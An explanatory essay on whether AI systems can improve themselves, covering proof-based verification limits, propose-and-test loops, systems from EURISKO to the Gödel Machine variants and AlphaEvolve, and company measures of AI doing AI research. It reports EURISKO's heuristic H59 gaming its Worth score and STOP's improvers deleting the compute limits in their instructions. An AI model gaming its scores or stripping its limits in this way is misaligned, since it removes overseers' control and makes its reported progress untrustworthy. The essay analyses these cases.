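The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that a rule like this misses infinitely many real improvements. The restriction is severe for machine learning, where nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that a new set of weights will write better code, so developers find out by training the model and trying it.

### Trusting a successor

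Proof-based self-improvement has a further problem if the successor will also act on proofs. Suppose machine A has to prove that machine B will behave well before switching it on, and B takes an action whenever it proves that the action is good. A can't work through all of B's future proofs in advance, so it needs to prove the general rule that any action B proves to be good really is good.

If B uses the same logical system as A, Löb's theorem gets in the way. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that in any logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

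if the system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X

A system that could prove that whatever it proves is true would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system can prove this about itself, or about a successor that uses the same proof system. If A could prove the general rule about good actions, it could prove that every action is good, including harmful ones.

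Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that each machine in a chain can verify only a successor that uses a weaker logical theory, as Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, each generation would be able to prove fewer statements than the last.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one way around the obstacle, which is to let the successor find proofs but not act on them. The original machine can check each proof line by line without trusting the successor. But it has to check everything at its own speed, which loses much of the benefit of a faster successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes different rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction.

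Another option is to use probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. It gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected reward has no incentive to modify itself. One condition is that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The paper presents these results as preliminary sketches and calls an assumption behind one of them "bold and unjustifiable". Because the results are about an agent staying the same, they also don't explain how it could recognise a successor that reasons better.

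The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent a machine from building a better machine, because a successor can be better even if nobody has proved it. People hire colleagues who know more than they do without proving that everything those colleagues conclude is true. The obstacle matters more to someone who wants a guarantee that a long chain of successors will keep the original goals.

### Propose and test

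Instead of requiring proofs, practical systems judge changes by statistical estimates or by results on external tests, according to Zhang and his co-authors. A model proposes an edit to some code, a program runs the edited version on a set of tasks, and the system keeps the edit if the score improves. The system can therefore use improvements that nobody could prove, but its progress depends on how good the test is.

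Suppose 5 percent of proposed edits are real improvements. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are good and 950 are not. If the test passes 90 percent of the good edits and 10 percent of the bad ones, the system accepts 45 good edits and 95 bad ones, so only 32 percent of the accepted edits are good. If it passes only 1 percent of the bad edits, the share rises to 83 percent. The table shows what happens with other numbers:

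| Proposals that are real improvements | Good edits that pass | Bad edits that pass | Accepted edits that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |

Rejecting bad edits matters much more than catching every good one. A test that misses half of the good edits but rarely passes a bad one works far better than a test that passes every good edit and a tenth of the bad ones. The last row shows that a test can become inadequate without changing, because the easy improvements may run out. When only 1 percent of proposals are good, more than half of the accepted edits are bad. How much this matters depends on whether the bad edits do harm or just make no difference.

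An obvious remedy is to test everything twice. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann calculated how much this kind of checking would help a machine that makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. On a problem with 10¹² operations, it would make about 100 errors, so its answer would be useless. If three such machines compared results after every operation and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong answer would be about one in 33 million.

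The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently, but copies of one AI model share blind spots. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to favour their own output when they revise it, and that they have difficulty correcting themselves without outside feedback. So testing the code by running it is usually a better safeguard than asking the same model to check it.

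### When checking is easier than generating

Propose-and-test works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can quickly check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, a simple program can check every step of a formal proof that took years to find. In such cases a system can produce thousands of bad candidates for every good one and still make progress.

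*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a good verifier, the part of the system that checks answers. Its approval must reliably indicate that an answer is correct, checking an answer must take much less computation than producing one, and a system trained to get its approval must not be able to get it for false answers. The paper argues that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three. Program execution tests only the inputs that are run, though, so code that works on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next one.

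The paper also simulates a weaker verifier, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the candidates' true quality. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates with this verifier brought only about half the gain of using a perfect one. In practice, the loss can be greater, because a system trained against a fixed verifier learns to exploit its mistakes. The paper cites an experiment in which the verifier's scores kept rising while true quality rose and then fell.

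Models also differ in how well they can check their own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. A model with 4 billion weights improved at puzzles with two or three people using its own feedback, but it couldn't progress to six to eight people without being given the correct answers. A smaller model often changed right answers into wrong ones. Other researchers have improved models of similar size using the models' own feedback, so the result may depend on the task and the type of model.

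Most everyday tasks don't come with a verifier, so researchers have started to generate verifiers automatically. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system for this and finds that its verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests tend to accept incorrect ones. The arithmetic above suggests that false rejections are less harmful, but the researchers have not yet tried their verifiers in a self-improvement loop.

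Some results take a lot of computing power to check, even when the right test is obvious. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

A test can also mislead when its scoring is accurate and nobody tries to cheat. In the ten-task version of an example from Moser and colleagues, the initial program solves every task correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others. After five rounds, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. They propose using the short time limit for most rounds and occasionally repeating the test with a longer one, which would reveal the loss.

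## What have self-improving programs achieved so far?

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves date back at least to EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976. Like nearly all later systems, it proposed changes and tested them, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require proof that a change was useful before making it. A higher test score means the program has become better at whatever the test measures. An intelligence explosion would also require the program to become better at making improvements, which is harder to show.

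### EURISKO

Lenat's previous program, AM, explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors and then to prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the new material.

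He therefore built EURISKO so that it could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. Each heuristic was a record with labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and its "Worth", a number up to 1,000 that rose when the heuristic proved useful. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a heuristic called H12. Because H12 had often succeeded, another heuristic recommended making it more general, and EURISKO replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with "or". The new version was considered much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

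EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated about 10,000 battles, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. They then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

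Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that findings like this had little to do with real naval design.

Lenat also contributed to the victories. He looked through the program's results about every twelve hours, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that even 40 percent is probably too generous, because Lenat was trying to promote his software. People can now investigate this. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for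 AM and EURISKO*, the files were password-protected until Lenat's death, and an enthusiast has since run the program with almost no changes.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, H59, reached a Worth of almost 999 without doing anything useful. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. In the end he put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

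EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled the whole process, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs. In 500 hours on mathematics, it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Its successes with heuristics depended on how Lenat had written them. When each one contained blocks of about 60 lines of code, automatic edits nearly always ruined it. After he split the blocks into slots of about three lines each, the same kinds of edits often produced something useful. EURISKO eventually proposed some new slots itself, but Lenat made the most important improvement to its ability to improve, over about six years.

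### Programs that rewrite their scaffolds

Language models remove much of this difficulty, because they can read a long program and propose an edit that suits its purpose. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one to improve a short program called an improver:

1. The improver takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.
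2. The researchers give the improver its own code as the program to improve. An improver's score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a practice task.
3. The new improver replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

The practice task was to find a pattern in labelled strings of ten bits. Each label depended on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions was odd or even, but some labels were wrong. The average score on new problems rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A weak model can damage the improver, which then has to make the next edit. In this experiment, at least, self-improvement worked only above a certain level of ability, as von Neumann had suggested for machines that build machines.

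The gains with GPT-4 carried over to other tasks. The researchers took an improver developed on the bit strings and tried it on five new problems. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75.1 percent, while the original improver's scored 21.2 percent. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

The system also got around its limits, as EURISKO had. The researchers first wrote limits on computing time and model use into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver removed them, so the researchers put the limits in the scoring function instead. They said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

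In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the scaffold of a complete coding agent. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, the system tested it and added it to the archive.

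After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problols on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software repositories, up from 20 percent. The agents had learned to edit particular lines instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Some useful changes came from agents that scored worse than their parents. The system could build on these changes because it kept every working agent, and a variant that kept only the latest agent did worse.

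Choosing the best of many agents exaggerates the gain, because the winner's score probably owes something to luck. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 problems used during the search but only 30.7 percent on the full test. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both. That much luck can't explain a 30-point rise on SWE-bench. But the starting agent was deliberately simple, so much of the rise was catching up with human engineers. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but worse than the best closed systems. The run took about two weeks.

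Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by how well that agent's descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This makes sense because the agent with the highest score isn't always the best starting point for further changes. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works on a problem.

The largest gain is in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026). Earlier systems based each edit on a single attempt at one problem. This one can also compare one agent's attempts at two different problems, to find a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same problem, to find what the more successful one did differently. With a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent without any change to the model's weights. Because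 the maximum score is 100 percent, the test leaves little room to measure further improvement.

### Improving one part of a system

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to improve code that a person chooses. The person writes a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores any candidate. The models propose changes to some of the better programs in a collection of those found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct ones to the collection. The search also keeps some variety, for example by including programs of different lengths, so that it doesn't settle too early on one approach. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes these steps.

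AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models, and one of its targets was part of the software that trains them. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel, a small routine that runs a huge number of times, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, because the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 percent of that time. Under Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 percent.

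AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions a program can score, and choosing how to score them can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent months discovering which goals and constraints would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, the program that calculates the score.

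The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simpler system, AutoResearch, in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen and decides whether to keep the change. The software company Verdent describes the set-up as "one file, one GPU, one metric". In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

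That is a saving of 11 percent, and about one experiment in 35 contributed to it. Karpathy had found the improvements on a smaller model and then applied them to a larger one, according to Fortune (2026), so they were not specific to the first model. But the second model was still small. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments on a model for company data. He also used a variant of the method to speed up Liquid, Shopify's software for web page templates, by 53 percent (Willison, 2026). The method is clearly useful for ordinary programming, but that use doesn't improve any AI system.

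Lambert doubts that such gains will add up to much better AI systems. He points out in Interconnects that a model can predict text more accurately without being more useful, and that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last few percent without harming other abilities. He compares the excitement to that over AutoML, which tried to automate the choice of network designs and settings when he was a doctoral student but never changed his work. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoResearch, because AutoML methods usually searched a list of options that people had written in advance, while a language model can rewrite any line of the code, but with either approach a better score on a narrow measure can fail to make a system more useful.

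The AutoResearch agent also doesn't improve itself. It runs on one model and improves the training of another, much weaker one, so after 700 experiments it is no better at research than it was at the start.

### Learning from its own games

The systems described so far did not change the weights of their language models. Zhang and colleagues considered letting their agents rewrite the code that trains the model, but postponed this because training costs so much. But some of the most impressive examples of self-improvement come from programs that change their weights by playing against themselves.

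In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves, as well as the winner of each game. Later searches then used the improved network.

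This works because the rules of Go determine who has won. Two beginners can't tell a good position from a bad one, but they can count the final score as reliably as two champions can. So every game is correctly labeled as a win or a loss, however badly the program plays. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games useful for learning.

AlphaGo Zero improved part of the process that trained it, because a better network helped the search find better moves for the network to learn from. But people had designed the search algorithm, the network's architecture and the training method, and these stayed fixed. Becoming better at Go didn't help the program redesign any of them.

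### Learning from its own text

Most writing can't be scored as a win or a loss, so a model that trains on everything it writes has no way to filter out its mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the resulting decline, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and so on. Later models became worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

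Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words, and a model generates a thousand-word text to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that the text doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on that text would never use the word, so no later generation could recover it.

The result depends on throwing the real data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by keeping everything, so that each new model trained on the real data and on the output of all earlier models. In a simple statistical model, they compared the two approaches:

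- If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error. After n rounds the error is n times as large as after the first.
- If the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total and add 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so neither does the total error, measured in the same units.

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and less than 1.64 times in the second. In their experiments with language models, accumulating data also avoided the collapse. AI companies can keep their old data, so model collapse is manageable and does not rule out training on a model's output.

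To improve, rather than just avoid collapse, a model needs something to select its better outputs. In STaR, an earlier method that Zelikman and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains only on the reasoning that led to correct answers. It can learn to solve harder problems this way, but someone has to supply the correct answers unless a proof checker or a set of tests can check the model's work.

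### Did the improver improve?

The table compares the main systems. In every case, people wrote the process that decides which changes to try and which to keep.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | What judged the changes | Gain | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and its own code | A small protected core | Simulations, Worth scores and Lenat | Two tournament wins | Edits to its control code always caused bugs |
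| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Language model and scoring | Scores on practice problems | 21% to 75% on 3-SAT | Got worse with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and procedures | Language model, archive rules and tests | Coding tests | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Below the best closed systems after 80 rounds |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and procedures | Language model and search method | Coding tests | 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot | Close to the test's maximum |
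| AlphaEvolve | Code chosen by the user | Language models and search method | The user's evaluator | 1% less training time for Gemini | Needs a score that a program can calculate |
| AutoResearch | One file of training code | The agent and the metric | Prediction of unseen text | 11% less training time for a small model | The agent itself didn't improve |
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | Search and training method | The rules of Go | Beat the champion versions of AlphaGo | Only plays Go |

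A rising score isn't enough to tell whether the improver got better. In a simple model by Liu and colleagues, an agent has many components, and each task needs several of them to work. Suppose there are 100 components and each task needs five, chosen at random. An agent with 30 faulty components solves about 17 percent of tasks. Repairing ten faults at a time raises this to 33 percent, then 59 percent, then 100 percent. The gains grow from 16 points to 26 to 41, so progress seems to accelerate even though every round repairs the same number of faults.

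A better test compares an improver that can change with one that can't. Zhang and colleagues ran their system again with the original agent making all the modifications. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the self-modifying version did better on both coding tests. The Self-Taught Optimizer's results on new tasks are also evidence of a better improver, because the researchers were scoring the improver itself. So the improvers in these two systems probably did improve. Neither experiment shows that each round of improvement made the next one larger or quicker.

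The gains often carried over to other models. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up from 19 percent for the same model in the original scaffold. The rise with OpenAI's o3-mini was smaller, from 23 to 33 percent. The scaffold from Liu's system reached 96.9 percent on Polyglot with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results show that not all the improvements were tricks specific to one model.

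Transfer between tests was less even. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself, which gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Polyglot problems mostly involve writing a single file, while SWE-bench problems can require changes to several, so the easier Polyglot problems may not have rewarded the skills that SWE-bench requires. All of these tests measure programming, and none measures whether an agent can choose a promising research question or design a better network.

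Most of the scaffold systems also share a limit with the compiler that optimises itself. A scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has, but it doesn't give the model new knowledge or improve its individual guesses. The gains should therefore shrink as the scaffold approaches the best one for that model, and further progress then depends on better models. AlphaEvolve's kernel is the clearest case of a system contributing to the models it runs on, and that contribution was small. If every generation of Gemini made the next one 1 percent cheaper to train, it would take 69 generations to halve the cost.

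## How much of AI research do AI systems now do?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and do a growing share of the experimental work there and at OpenAI. People at both companies still choose the research questions and decide which results to trust. Most of the evidence comes from the companies. By their measures, the amount of work AI does has risen far faster than any measure of how quickly AI is improving.

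Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of making a model into six kinds: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Suppose a team wants a model that makes fewer mistakes in long calculations. The team has to decide that the problem is worth the computing time, design a change to the training data and write the code. It then has to train one small model with the change and one without, compare the two, and persuade colleagues to use the change in the next large model.

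Epoch splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

### Choosing questions and designing experiments

AI systems do the least at the start of this process. OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents wrote for its research organisation into Epoch's six categories. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a very small share of the total.

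Anthropic tested a smaller kind of decision, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

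The researcher had gone wrong at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models made the better choice only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, the model would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at over two thirds of such moments. Claude may be a useful adviser to a researcher who is stuck, but the test gives little reason to let it make the decisions.

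Claude agents have also designed all the experiments in a research project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

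Systems that propose ideas and test them are suited to problems with a definite score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

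Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and authors may prefer their own approach. But the study is a useful check on the companies' demonstrations because experts judged the research as a whole instead of relying on a score. It suggests that agents can do all the technical work in a project and still not produce a result that specialists accept.

### Coding, training and checking

Coding is the most automated step. Anthropic says it could trace more than 80 percent of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and other software generates some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

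Engineers still decide what the code should achieve, but they no longer have to explain how. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. OpenAI reports a similar change. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several of its teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped holding them.

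Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

The models' results can be usefully compared because the task stayed the same. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be taken as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving on Gemini's training time is a better guide to what one optimisation can do for a large production system.

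Large training runs are harder to hand over to AI. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outside investigators had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

AI systems also check some of the work. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. A Claude model also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeed. By its count, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the judge misses the same errors as the model that did the work, the real rate is lower.

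### The companies' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index based on Epoch's scale. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

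The index measures how people and Claude divide the work, not how much of the progress is due to Claude. The underlying change may also have been less abrupt than the rise from 1 to 26 percent suggests, since a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from level 3 to level 4 if they were already close to the line. That line is hard to draw because it depends on how closely a person directed the work. Anthropic had its own models do the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

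OpenAI describes the system it reported in September 2026 as an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, so its reported success rates may not represent all the work.

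OpenAI also counts how long its agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, whereas before June the agents ran for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

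### Time horizons

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours two years later. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. This change raises growth over a year from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 8.

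A twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for twelve hours. With a 50% chance of success on each task, an agent would finish a project of four such tasks in a row only one time in sixteen if nobody corrected its failures. The tasks are also tidier than research usually is. Epoch contrasts retraining a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear standard of success.

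Time horizons became an unreliable measure in 2026 because the tasks had become too easy for the systems. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the curve of its success rate against task length falls to 50 percent where there is little data, so the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In March, METR had corrected one of its modelling assumptions, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of rapid improvement up to early 2026, but they can't show whether improvement has sped up since.

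### Trials and surveys

Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't measure how much faster people work with AI. METR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought the cut had been 20 percent.

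That trial tested the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) tried to repeat it with newer tools but decided the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part, since they would have to do some of their work without AI. For example, if AI saves five developers half their time and another five a tenth, the average saving is 30 percent. If four of the first five refuse to join, the average among the rest is only 17 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time properly for developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't reliably estimate how much more.

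Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's impressions. In a later survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected a gap like this because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to matter less. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody was going to spend that long on them.

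Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as without AI. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the whole company. The 2025 trial also showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

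### Why more code is not faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

A study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, developers do 2.8 times as much coding and produce 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may have improved the releases, but downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that users didn't benefit much from it.

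Code has no effect until someone has decided it is worth having, checked it and combined it with everything else. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a study of Anthropic's own workforce, in which the company's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions or approval. If an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session, doubling its speed shortens the session by only 10 minutes.

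People also spend more of their time supervising AI. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and overseeing AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Code in AI research is also only a means of running experiments, which need chips. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any other time since tracking began in January 2025. But its supply of compute had also grown greatly, so the agents weren't the only cause of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures like these.

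### Has the pace doubled?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, enough to produce two years of progress in one.

Outsiders had reached similar conclusions. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, also showed the best public models improving steadily, by about 14 points a year, from September 2024 to September 2026.

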